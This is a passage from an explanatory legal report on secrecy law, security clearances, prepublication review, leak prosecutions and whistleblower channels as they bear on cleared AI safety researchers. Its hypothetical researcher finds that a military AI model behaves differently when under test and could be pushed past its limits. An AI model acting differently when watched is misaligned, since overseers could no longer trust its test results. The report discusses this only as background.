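| Weights of a commercial model | Officials can't classify them | An agency pays for a version, or engineers train one on secret data |
| A company's training methods | Officials can't classify them, but can impose secrecy on a patent application | An agency pays for the development |
| A company's own safety tests | Officials can't classify them, except for any nuclear weapons data in them | The company runs the tests for an agency |
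| Government tests of a company's model | Officials can classify the results | Nothing further is needed |

The nuclear exception could matter when people test commercial AI models. Testers might ask a model how to design a warhead and get a correct answer that the government has never released. On the government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the transcript would contain Restricted Data even though neither the testers nor the company had a clearance. A company would struggle to judge such answers on its own, since it could not lawfully see the secrets it needed to compare them with. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, on a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions.

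Export law can restrict some of the same material without making it secret from Americans. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, then abandoned it in May. Officials evidently believed that existing law let them restrict exports of privately owned weights. But the rule exempted published weights, and it would not have stopped an employee from describing a safety problem to an American newspaper.

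Companies can also accept limits that the government could not impose. The White House order of June 2026 lets developers volunteer unreleased models for inspection, under terms that include "nondisclosure requirements." These may mainly keep officials from revealing the company's trade secrets, but they could also lead to agreements that stop the company's staff from discussing what the inspectors found. Apart from the nuclear exception, the government needs its own test, a contract or the company's consent before it can make a privately discovered AI danger secret. Officials may get that consent through informal pressure, as they apparently did in the cryptography pause.

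### Standard Form 312

The nondisclosure agreement that clearance holders sign is usually Standard Form 312, a short contract with the United States. Both company employees and civil servants sign it, and each signer makes the promise personally, so her employer can't release her from it.

The first paragraph of the 2013 version of the agreement defines what a clearance holder must protect, including unmarked documents, spoken remarks and information that officials are still deciding whether to classify. The agreement therefore still binds a researcher who describes a fault in a classified system before anyone has marked her report as classified. In the second paragraph, she acknowledges that she has received a security briefing.

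In the third paragraph, she makes the central promise never to divulge classified information unless she has officially verified that the recipient may receive it, or the responsible agency has given written permission. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorized official before telling an outsider. This matters in AI work because the same technique may appear in a published paper and a secret program. Reading about the technique in the paper doesn't entitle her to say that the program uses it.

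The fourth paragraph warns her that she may lose her clearance and her job if she breaches the agreement, and lists criminal statutes that may also apply. In the fifth, she signs over to the government any money she earns from an unauthorized disclosure of classified information. In the sixth, she accepts that the government may ask a court to stop her from disclosing classified information. The seventh says that the information belongs to the government or is under its control, and requires her to return any classified material when the job ends or an official asks for it. Under the eighth, all these duties last for the rest of her life unless the government releases her in writing. The ninth keeps the other clauses in force if a court strikes one down.

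The agreement's tenth paragraph preserves the signer's existing rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing or public danger to an inspector general, and to use any other whistleblower protection. Congress required this statement in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. For years, it had also attached conditions to spending bills to stop agencies from using secrecy agreements to override whistleblower laws. The eleventh paragraph lists particular statutes, and in the last the signer confirms that she has read the agreement and had her questions answered.

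The agreement's tenth paragraph preserves existing rights but creates no new ones, so it doesn't cover a complaint that no whistleblower law covers. It does prevent a manager from arguing that a clearance holder signed away rights she already had. That helps her if her employer says the agreement forbids her to talk to anyone outside the project.

In November 2026, the White House issued an executive order telling contractors to report congressional requests and withhold material that the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so an employee's legal rights to approach Congress should remain. But her company would have a strong reason not to give a committee the documents that would support her account.

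### The stricter promise for compartments

People who enter an intelligence compartment sign a further agreement, Form 4414, which covers Sensitive Compartmented Information. It repeats much of the standard form and adds prepublication review. The signer must submit to the government anything she prepares for the public that contains or purports to contain compartmented information, or that describes activities related to it. The form expressly includes fiction. She must submit the text before showing it to anyone who lacks access, who can include a co-author, an editor or her own lawyer. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond, and the duty lasts for life.

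For an AI researcher, this could restrict a whole later career. Suppose the researcher in our example moves from her company to a university and writes a paper on why models behave differently under test. She uses only public models, but she began to suspect one of the causes while working in the compartment. She has reason to submit the draft for review, and should do so before her students see it. Six weeks is a long wait in a field where a new model can make a paper out of date in a few months. The agency may also want to cut a sentence that her colleagues could have written freely.

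The Supreme Court approved lifelong review in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst, had published a book about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but the Court still ruled against him, 6 to 3, without hearing oral argument. It held that he had violated his position of trust by skipping the review, because the CIA was entitled to judge what was safe to publish and he was not. He had to hand over all his profits, about $140,000 by then. The dissenters objected that the majority had created a drastic remedy for a book that revealed no secrets.

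Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence lawyer, and four other former officials and service members challenged the modern prepublication review system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that agencies used vague standards, took too long and gave reviewers enough discretion to suppress criticism. In 2021, a federal appeals court accepted that the plaintiffs could sue but rejected their claims. It treated *Snepp* as controlling and found the agencies' rules reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. An author can still ask a court to review a particular deletion, but has little prospect of overturning the requirement to submit work for review.

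In principle, reviewers may remove only classified information, so the researcher could probably publish an essay arguing that defense agencies deploy AI models too quickly. But reviewers would be most likely to remove her strongest evidence, and readers might reasonably find the argument unconvincing without it.

### Losing the money, the clearance and the job

The government can sue someone who breaks these promises for the profits, even without a criminal conviction. It sued Edward Snowden, who published a memoir in 2019 without submitting it to the CIA or NSA, and in 2020 a federal court ordered him to give up more than $5 million. The threat is serious for anyone who hopes to live on a book, but it doesn't deter a researcher who gives her test results to a reporter for free.

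Losing the clearance is the more general threat. The worker immediately loses access to the system she was worried about, and if her job requires a clearance, she usually loses the job too. A researcher at a large AI company may be better off than a career intelligence officer, because her employer could move her to a commercial product. A company that works only for defense agencies may have nowhere to move her.

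In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court sharply limited her chances of reversing such a decision. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy denied him a clearance because of past criminal convictions and a drinking problem, then removed him because he could not do the job without one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes between federal employees and their agencies. The Court held, 5 to 3, that the Board could not review the Navy's judgment about his trustworthiness. It could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

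The Court reasoned that officials deciding on a clearance must predict whether a person might someday reveal secrets, and that a board without their expertise has no good basis for correcting them. The Court also said that nobody has a right to a clearance. But an official who wants to punish a dissenter can cite doubts about her judgment, and a reviewer who can't examine those doubts may never discover the real motive.

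*Egan* leaves room for some review. The Court said Congress could provide for more, and Congress has since barred agencies from using clearance decisions to punish protected disclosures. Employees of defense contractors normally receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Also in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to pursue constitutional claims even though the law gave the agency's director wide power to fire people. Neither case settles whether a court may stop a revocation that a president ordered as political retaliation, a question now before a federal appeals court.

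### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump began revoking critics' security clearances on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He started with former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son, accusing them of using their official standing to influence an election. In March, he issued an order to "revoke any active security clearances" held by a list of named people. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) recounts that they included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and the New York attorney general, Letitia James. The stated reason was that their access to classified information no longer served the national interest. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, revoked 37 more clearances, accusing current and former officials of politicizing intelligence,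 leaking it or breaking professional standards.

The action against Chris Krebs is more relevant to private AI companies. Krebs had led the government's cybersecurity agency and contradicted Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. In April 2025, Trump revoked his clearance and accused him of abusing his office. Trump also ordered officials to suspend, pending a review, the clearances of people at organizations connected with Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned within days. The suspension threatened colleagues who had taken no part in the dispute, and an AI company with classified contracts could conclude that keeping a prominent critic on staff is a risk.

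Mark Zaid, a lawyer on the March list, has taken his challenge furthest. He has represented government employees and whistleblowers for more than three decades, including the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump had called him "a disgrace" and suggested suing him, "maybe for treason" (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). In February 2025, Zaid had sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who feared reprisals for investigating the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

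Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid on December 23, 2025. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the decision stopped the government from applying the March order, which also targeted 14 other people, to him. Ali distinguished the judgment that someone is a security risk, which *Egan* protects, from the way the government reached its decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali reasoned that Zaid had received no individual review and would probably be able to show that the government had retaliated against him for representing whistleblowers and other opponents. Ali also reasoned that the revocation had damaged Zaid's career and reputation without due process and interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

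The government appealed in January 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, its brief argues that the Constitution gives the president control over access to secrets, and that courts have no standard for assessing his judgment of a person's trustworthiness. The brief makes the same argument against claims that a plaintiff frames as constitutional. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that a government lawyer told the judges at the May 14 hearing that they could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

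Four law firms that Trump had targeted with executive orders argued their cases on the same day. All four had won in the lower court, and the Justice Department (2026) lists Zaid's case as related in its appeal of those rulings. After the hearing, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports Zaid, listed his appeal as awaiting a decision. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling since.

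If the government wins on its broadest argument, a cleared AI researcher could lose her access for criticizing the president and have no claim in court, even with written proof of the motive. A victory for Zaid would give her only limited help, because his evidence was unusually good. The president had insulted him publicly and put him on a list without any individual review. She would find it much harder to challenge an agency that quietly opened a file on her, gave her a hearing and cited careless handling of documents. The case could also affect which lawyers can help her, because she can't discuss the classified part of her complaint with an attorney who lacks a clearance, and the government decides which attorneys get one.

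Frank Kendall was secretary of the Air Force under Biden. On August 7, 2026, the Pentagon revoked his clearance, alleging that he had disclosed classified information about Air Force One's capabilities to the media, according to CBS News' *Pentagon revokes security clearance of former Air Force chief* (2026). The aircraft is a jet that Qatar gave to the United States. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. He said he would sue and that the administration has a history of stripping critics of their clearances, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Former Air Force secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports.

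A week later, Kendall planned to sue alongside other people who say the administration revoked their clearances without due process, according to *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (Stassis, 2026). Zaid was preparing the group's case, but no report of a filing has appeared. The Pentagon's reason is more specific than the one Trump gave for the March list, and if it is true, it describes an ordinary breach of the nondisclosure agreement. The public can't easily check it, because the Pentagon would have to confirm which of Kendall's remarks was accurate and classified to show that he revealed a secret, and he can't freely discuss the classified details in his own defense.

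## When is disclosing classified AI information a crime?

Someone can lose a clearance, a job or the profits from a book without being convicted of a crime. A conviction requires a statute that covers what she did, and no single US statute covers every disclosure of classified information. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes a patchwork of overlapping laws. Which laws apply depends on the information, who disclosed it, who received it and what the discloser intended. When prosecutors charge people for talking to reporters, they mostly use the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917 as the country entered World War I.

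No publicly known prosecution has concerned a warning about AI safety, so anyone applying these laws to such a warning has to reason from cases about satellite photographs, diplomatic cables and drone strikes.

### The elements of the offense

Section 793(d) of the federal criminal code covers people with lawful access to defense information, such as a researcher with a security clearance who ran the tests herself. Section 793(e) covers people who hold it without authorization. The U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* makes it a crime for either group to willfully pass material "relating to the national defense" to someone "not entitled to receive it".

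The Act doesn't define "national defense". In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), which concerned naval intelligence reports sold to a Soviet agent, the Supreme Court called the term a "generic concept of broad connotations" that extends beyond the armed forces to "related activities of national preparedness". Later courts narrowed this a little by requiring that the government have held the information closely. In 1945, an appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had used public sources to compile reports on American aviation for a German company. Disclosure must also be at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign government. Juries decide whether these requirements are met. A secrecy marking is neither necessary nor sufficient, although Mulligan and Elsea find that judges usually accept the government's word that material is damaging.

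"Willfully" generally means that the person knew she was breaking the law. People with clearances can rarely deny this, because their nondisclosure agreement lists the criminal statutes. The Justice Department's *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged* quotes messages from Courtney Williams, whom prosecutors charged in April 2026 with giving a journalist secrets about an Army unit. She allegedly replied "they tell you everyday" when someone asked how she knew she might face legal trouble.

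If the charge concerns "information" rather than a document or other physical item, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had "reason to believe" it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecuting someone for describing a test result aloud therefore requires more proof than prosecuting them for disclosing the written report. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a trial judge read this as requiring a bad-faith purpose, but later judges declined to follow him. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge held that a trained government employee's reason to believe could largely be inferred from the information's classification.

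The Act's wording about helping a foreign nation could cover AI safety findings that benefit every country. In *Gorin*, the Court noted that the Act does not distinguish between friend and enemy. Suppose a researcher discovers that a common training method produces models that misbehave outside tests. Her finding would help every country that builds such models avoid the fault, and she might consider that the best reason to publish it. Under a literal reading of the Act, that benefit also gives her reason to believe the finding could be used to a foreign nation's advantage. No court appears to have considered such a case, and a jury might well be reluctant to convict.

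The last element, that the recipient was unauthorized, is usually the easiest to prove. Courts use the classification rules to decide who is entitled to receive the information, so a reporter never qualifies, and a colleague with a clearance but no need to know may not either.

Each violation carries up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Conspirators face the same maximum, and prosecutors generally have ten years to bring charges. A person can also break the law without telling anyone. Under Section 793, it is a crime to willfully keep defense material that an official has asked to have returned, or to lose it through gross negligence, though prosecutions for negligence are rare. Under another statute, knowingly taking classified documents to an unauthorized place to keep them there carries up to five years in prison. A researcher who took home a copy of her classified test report to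 prove she had warned her managers could be charged under that statute even if she never showed it to anyone.

Section 794 covers "classic spying". It applies to people who pass defense information to a foreign government, its agents or its citizens, with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to hurt the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment or, in some circumstances, death.

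### Codes, intercepts and nuclear data

Section 798 protects classified information about codes, ciphers and communications intelligence (the interception of other people's messages). The maximum prison term is again ten years. In *National security information disclosures and the role of intent*, Papandrea (2015) places it among later laws that Congress passed with limited intent requirements. The government must show that the person acted "knowingly and willfully". Mulligan and Elsea say it must also show that the disclosure harmed US interests or benefited a foreign government to the detriment of the United States, but the statute's wording is ambiguous, and that condition may apply only to people who "use" the information.

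The section matters for AI because the National Security Agency (NSA) both intercepts communications and tests commercial models. If the hypothetical researcher's model sorted intercepted messages for the NSA, a description of its faults might be classified information about communications intelligence. Prosecutors could then rely on the classification instead of persuading a jury that the faults related to national defense. The section would not ordinarily apply to a mathematician at an AI company who found a weakness in encryption on her own, because no agency would have classified her result. That could change if the NSA's reported draft rules on cryptography research became binding and brought such results under government control.

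The Atomic Energy Act has its own offenses for Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment it exists. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to people who hold the data "lawfully or unlawfully", whether or not they have a clearance. According to Mulligan and Elsea, someone who discloses the data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison and a $100,000 fine. If the person only had reason to believe the disclosure would have that effect, the maximum is ten years and $50,000.

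A lesser offense covers current and former government employees, soldiers and contractors who give Restricted Data to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is unauthorized. Prosecutors do not have to prove any expected harm. FindLaw's *Disclosure of Restricted Data* lists the penalty as a fine of up to $12,500. An AI tester who published a transcript in which a model gave an accurate warhead design could fall under the heavier provisions, even if she meant only to show that the model was dangerous. She could argue that she could not have known the design was accurate.

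### Why a good motive is not a defense

In an Espionage Act trial, the jury decides what the defendant knew and did. Her reasons are not an element of the crime, so judges tend to exclude evidence of them as irrelevant. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War, later recalled that his lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied it, but the prosecutor objected and the judge would not let him answer. Mulligan and Elsea found that no defendant had ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure.

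Perry (2014), in *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, found that none of the three main whistleblower protections for intelligence staff shielded a person from criminal liability for going to the media.

Defendants have also invoked the First Amendment. The leading case is *United States v. Morison*. Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent classified satellite photographs of a Soviet ship to the British magazine *Jane's Defence Weekly*. He said he wanted Americans to see the Soviet threat and support a larger defense budget, while the government said he wanted money and a job at the magazine. A jury convicted him in 1985, and he received two years in prison. He argued on appeal that the Espionage Act was meant for spies and that the First Amendment protected disclosures to the press.

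The appeals court rejected both arguments in 1988. Its main opinion compared Morison to a thief who wanted to use the First Amendment as a shield. Two of the three judges wrote separately that the free-speech concerns were real but still upheld the conviction. President Bill Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001. Courts have since followed the ruling in other leak cases. In 2011, for example, a judge rejected a First Amendment challenge to the charges against Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor who had told a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear plans.

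People who never promised to keep a secret have a stronger constitutional argument. In *Rosen*, the government prosecuted two lobbyists who had received secrets from a Pentagon analyst. The judge let the case proceed but required so much proof of intent that the government dropped it. The United States has never prosecuted a traditional news organization for publishing leaked material. A newspaper that printed the researcher's test results would therefore run a much smaller risk than she would.

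### Wrongly classified information

Presidential rules forbid officials to classify information to hide embarrassment or lawbreaking, but a breach of those rules is at best a partial defense. In *Morison*, Judge James Phillips wrote that the fact of classification is "merely probative, not conclusive" on whether information could do damage. Otherwise, he said, the Espionage Act would become the "simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact". But he also thought that classification must be conclusive on who may receive the information. If a manager had stamped a harmless safety report Secret to protect his reputation, a researcher who gave it to a reporter could argue that the disclosure threatened nobody, but not that the reporter was entitled to have the report.

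She could not make even the first argument under some other statutes. In *Scarbeck v. United States* (1962), an appeals court upheld a conviction for giving classified documents to foreign agents without requiring proof that officials had classified them properly. Another appeals court took the same view of section 798 in *United States v. Boyce* (1979).

In 2010, a grand jury indicted Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, on ten felony counts, five of them under the Espionage Act, in an investigation of articles about NSA mismanagement in *The Baltimore Sun*. It then emerged that much of the information was unclassified or that other officials had discussed it publicly. The judge also rejected the government's proposed substitutes for secret evidence because they would not have let Drake present his case properly. After more than a year facing the possibility of decades in prison, Drake pleaded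 guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. The judge reportedly called the government's conduct "unconscionable".

### People who said they acted for the public

| Person and year charged | Disclosure | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg, 1971 | The Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War | Espionage Act, theft of government property, conspiracy | Judge ended the case in 1973 over government misconduct |
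| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | More than 250,000 diplomatic cables, airstrike video and other files | Military charges, including Espionage Act counts and aiding the enemy | Acquitted of aiding the enemy; 35 years on other charges, cut to about seven |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Files on NSA surveillance | Two Espionage Act counts, including one under section 798, and theft | No trial; he lives in Russia |
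| Reality Winner, 2017 | One NSA report on Russian hacking around the 2016 election | One Espionage Act count | Five years and three months |
| Daniel Hale, 2019 | Documents on drone killings | Espionage Act and theft | Three years and nine months |

Ellsberg went free because the government had secretly wiretapped people and broken into his psychiatrist's office, so his case did not establish that people may disclose secrets for a good cause. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, sent her material to the website WikiLeaks, and President Obama shortened her sentence in 2017. Hale, a former Air Force analyst and contractor, pleaded guilty to giving a reporter documents about the military's "targeted killing" program. *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, ranked his 45-month sentence as the fourth longest at the time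 among Espionage Act cases of this kind.

Prison sentences don't closely match the amount disclosed. Winner, an NSA contractor, released a single report and received a longer sentence than Hale. Most defendants plead guilty, so plea deals with prosecutors matter a great deal, and few juries hear the evidence.

The case closest to a warning about a dangerous program did reach a jury. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, had worked on an operation to pass flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran through a Russian scientist. He took his concerns to Senate Intelligence Committee staff, and the operation later appeared in a book by the *New York Times* reporter James Risen. Sterling denied being the source, but the jury convicted him on nine counts in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. His report to Congress did not protect him from prosecution for what the jury believed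 he had told Risen.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have recently charged a wider range of people. In June 2025, a judge sentenced Asif Rahman, a former CIA employee, to three years and one month for leaking secret analyses of Israel's plans to attack Iran. The Intercept (2025) reported that prosecutors wanted a much longer term, but the judge gave weight to his quick guilty plea and cooperation.

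Williams's case is more relevant to workplace dissent. She had worked for Delta Force, an elite Army unit, and told the journalist Seth Harp about sexual harassment and discrimination there. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026), she insisted that he quote her by name. She faces four counts under section 793(d), each with a maximum sentence of ten years, and in April a magistrate judge ordered her held under house arrest until trial. Harp calls her a courageous whistleblower. The government says she revealed tactics and the names of unit members, and an FBI official called the indictment "a stark warning to all current and former clearance holders". Harassment is not a military secret, so the trial should depend on what else she said. An AI researcher would have the same difficulty, since it is hard to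 make a safety complaint convincing without describing the system.

In October, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor. Prosecutors accuse him of opening five classified reports outside his duties and sharing information with a journalist who publishes a newsletter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026). A judge released him on bail, which Gosztola (2026), in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, calls a rare development.

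Prosecutors also charged James Comey, the former FBI director, on October 5. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026) reports that both counts concern a disclosure that someone else allegedly made to a reporter exactly ten years earlier. Comey denies the charges, and his lawyers have asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that two earlier investigations found no grounds for prosecution and that the government acted too late and without a grand jury. The case shows that a person who discloses information under a tolerant administration may still be charged under a hostile one.

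### The invented researcher

Suppose the invented researcher gives a reporter her test results. An adversary could use them to make a military model exceed its limits, so they almost certainly relate to the national defense. She has lawful access to the results, has signed a promise to protect them and knows that the reporter has no clearance, so the government would have a strong case under section 793(d). She could argue that publication would make the country safer by forcing the agency to repair the model, but the jury would have to decide whether the results could do damage, without weighing that damage against the benefits.

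A cleared employee who says only that she resigned over safety probably commits no crime, because her resignation and her opinion are not defense information. The exception would be if she names a project whose existence is secret. Even if the contract is public, a reporter will want to know what frightened her, and answering or confirming the reporter's guess could disclose defense information.

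A general description of the danger is the hardest disclosure to assess. AI companies and academics have published evidence that models can behave differently when they appear to be under test. If the researcher repeats this about AI models in general, she reveals nothing that the government holds closely. But if she says she has seen the problem in a system the military is about to use, listeners who know her employer may be able to work out which system she means. The government would then say that she had confirmed a weakness in a particular weapon or intelligence tool. Prosecutors would have to prove that she had reason to believe her words could do harm, which would be difficult if the remark was vague, so they might not bring charges. She could not know beforehand whether they would, and her agency could revoke her clearance even if she was never prosecuted.

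### Britain, Canada and China

Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 is broader than the American law in some ways, but its maximum sentence is lower, at two years in prison. Members of the intelligence services commit an offense if they disclose any information about their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. For other officials and for government contractors, the prosecution must generally show that a disclosure about defense was damaging. An AI company employee working on a Ministry of Defence contract would usually count as a government contractor, and could argue in her defense that she had no reasonable cause to expect damage.

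Neither group can use the public interest as a defense. David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said he was exposing wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act contained no such defense and that its absence was compatible with the right to free expression. The judges reasoned that Shayler could have taken his concerns to designated officials or asked for permission to publish, and could have challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted him, and he received a six-month prison sentence.

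In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on legal reform, proposed adding a public interest defense to the Official Secrets Act 1989. A defendant would escape conviction if she proved that it was in the public interest for the recipient to know the information and for her to disclose it the way she did. The Commission also wanted an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns. But it would have removed the need to prove damage in cases against public servants and raised the maximum sentence. Parliament rewrote the older espionage laws in 2023 but did not add the defense to the 1989 Act.

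Canada has had a narrow public-interest defense since 2001. It applies only to people "permanently bound to secrecy", mostly intelligence staff and others whom the government has notified, and only if they disclose information to reveal a crime that someone has committed, or is about to commit, while working for the government. They must ordinarily have told a senior official first and then an independent review body, and have waited a reasonable time for a response, unless disclosure is necessary to avoid death or serious injury. The court then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. The defense would probably fail at the outset for a Canadian counterpart of the invented researcher, because deploying a model that one's own staff consider unsafe is not in itself a crime.

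Chinese law gives whistleblowers even less protection. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense, and contains no public-interest defense. It also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. Staff who leave posts involving secrets face temporary restrictions on employment and foreign travel. Under the criminal law, officials who leak state secrets can receive up to seven years in prison, and anyone who unlawfully gives such secrets to a foreign person or organization can face life imprisonment. A Chinese AI researcher who sent a safety warning to a colleague at a foreign laboratory could fall under the harsher provision, even if the colleague was only trying to fix the same problem.

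## Which reporting channels are open to cleared staff, and have they worked?

A cleared worker who wants to report a danger lawfully must find an official entitled to hear it. US law names such officials for every group of cleared workers. But Congress and several presidents wrote the rules piecemeal, often after a scandal. Which officials a worker can go to, and how the worker is protected against reprisal, depend on who employs the worker and which agency pays for the work.

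### Channels for each kind of worker

| Worker | Permitted recipients of a classified report | Governing law | Remedy for reprisal | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency employee outside intelligence | Inspector general, Office of Special Counsel, agency head's designee; Congress, if the secret comes from a non-intelligence agency and reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Whistleblower Protection Act; 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) for clearances | Merit Systems Protection Board can order reinstatement and back pay | Yes, by an appeals court, but not for a lost clearance |
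| Intelligence employee | Supervisors, agency head, inspectors general, director of national intelligence, the congressional intelligence committees | 1998 Act for procedure; Presidential Policy Directive 19, 50 U.S.C. 3234 and 3341(j) for reprisal | Inspector general investigates, agency head decides, outside panel may review | No |
| Intelligence contractor's employee | Much the same | The same, with full coverage since 2018 | Much the same | No |
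| Ordinary defense contractor's employee | Inspector general, members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, responsible company managers | 10 U.S.C. 4701; 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) for clearances | Pentagon can order reinstatement, back pay and damages | Yes, including a jury trial, but not for a lost clearance |
| Energy Department laboratory employee | Much the same, plus Energy Department officials | 41 U.S.C. 4712; department rules; 42 U.S.C. 5851 for nuclear safety | Department or, for nuclear safety, the Labor Department can order relief | Yes, except for intelligence work or a lost clearance |
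| Member of the armed forces | Members of Congress, inspectors general, chain of command | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Inspector general investigates, a records board can reverse the harm | Limited review of the board's decision |

None of these laws suspends the secrecy rules. A worker who is allowed to tell a member of Congress about a classified fault still has to do it in a secure room or on a secure network.

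The invented researcher works for a company under contract to a defense agency, so two rows of the table could apply to her. The defense contractor statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, is the better of the two. If her company fires her for a protected report, she can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the department refuses relief, or has generally not decided within 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

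But Congress excluded a contractor's employee from that statute's coverage if her report relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or if she discovered the information while working on an intelligence agency's contract. Suppose her company sells the same model to an Army logistics office and to the NSA. If she finds a fault while working on the Army contract, she can eventually put her case to a jury, but if she finds it while working on the NSA contract, she can't sue under the statute, and executive branch officials make the final decision.

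Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories are divided in the same way. Private organizations run nearly all of these laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, so most of the scientists are contractor employees. A laboratory scientist who works for the department's own intelligence office falls under the intelligence rules.

Service members have a broad right to contact Congress, and nobody may restrict their lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general. However, DeVine notes that the statute that covers them has no procedure for protecting classified information in such a report. An Air Force officer who tests AI for drones would have a clear right to raise a concern with her senator, but she would have no written instructions for discussing the classified parts of it.

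A separate statute covers FBI staff. Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst, used it in October 2026 to tell two senators about orders to investigate people who had protested against immigration raids. According to the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), a letter from her lawyers, she had raised the matter internally and then suffered reprisals that drove her out of the bureau.

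### Protection from reprisal

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence workers a way to report concerns to Congress but did not forbid reprisals against those who used it. A 2010 law banned reprisals for complaints to the intelligence community's new inspector general but set out no way to enforce the ban.

President Obama issued the first detailed rules in October 2012 in Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids agencies from punishing someone for a protected disclosure through personnel decisions or by taking away a clearance. Congress put most of this into statute in 2014. One section, 50 U.S.C. 3234, covers personnel actions such as dismissal, demotion and bad performance reviews in the intelligence agencies, and another, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), covers clearances across the government.

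Edward Snowden said in 2013 that the official channels offered a contractor no protection. He had a point about job reprisals, because the directive did not protect contractors' employees against them. In January 2018 Congress gave those employees specific protection for both their jobs and their clearances.

Jobs and clearances have separate rules, so a disclosure may be protected under one set but not the other. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances* notes that the directive, unlike the Whistleblower Protection Act, does not protect disclosures to the press. If a civilian at the Commerce Department tells a reporter about an unclassified danger in an AI system, the Act may protect her from dismissal, but the directive would not stop the department from revoking her clearance over the same conversation, and she may need the clearance to do her job.

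An intelligence worker who suffers a reprisal starts with her own agency's inspector general. If she loses there, she has 60 days to ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an external panel, according to ODNI's official guide, *What Are My IC Protections?* If that inspector general chooses to convene one, three inspectors general with no stake in the case have 270 days to decide.

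Even a worker who wins at both stages may get nothing. Under the directive, the agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendations of the inspector general and the panel but can reject them. In clearance cases, an agency can defend itself by showing that it would probably have taken the same action anyway. For most other federal employees, the agency must prove this by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. The clearance statute also caps compensatory damages at $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

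An employee who appeals the loss of her clearance is supposed to keep her government employment during the appeal, where practicable. This doesn't protect a company researcher, because she doesn't work for the government, and her employer can take her off the contract the day she loses her clearance. Since *Egan*, the courts have mostly declined to second-guess clearance decisions.

### The 1998 Act step by step

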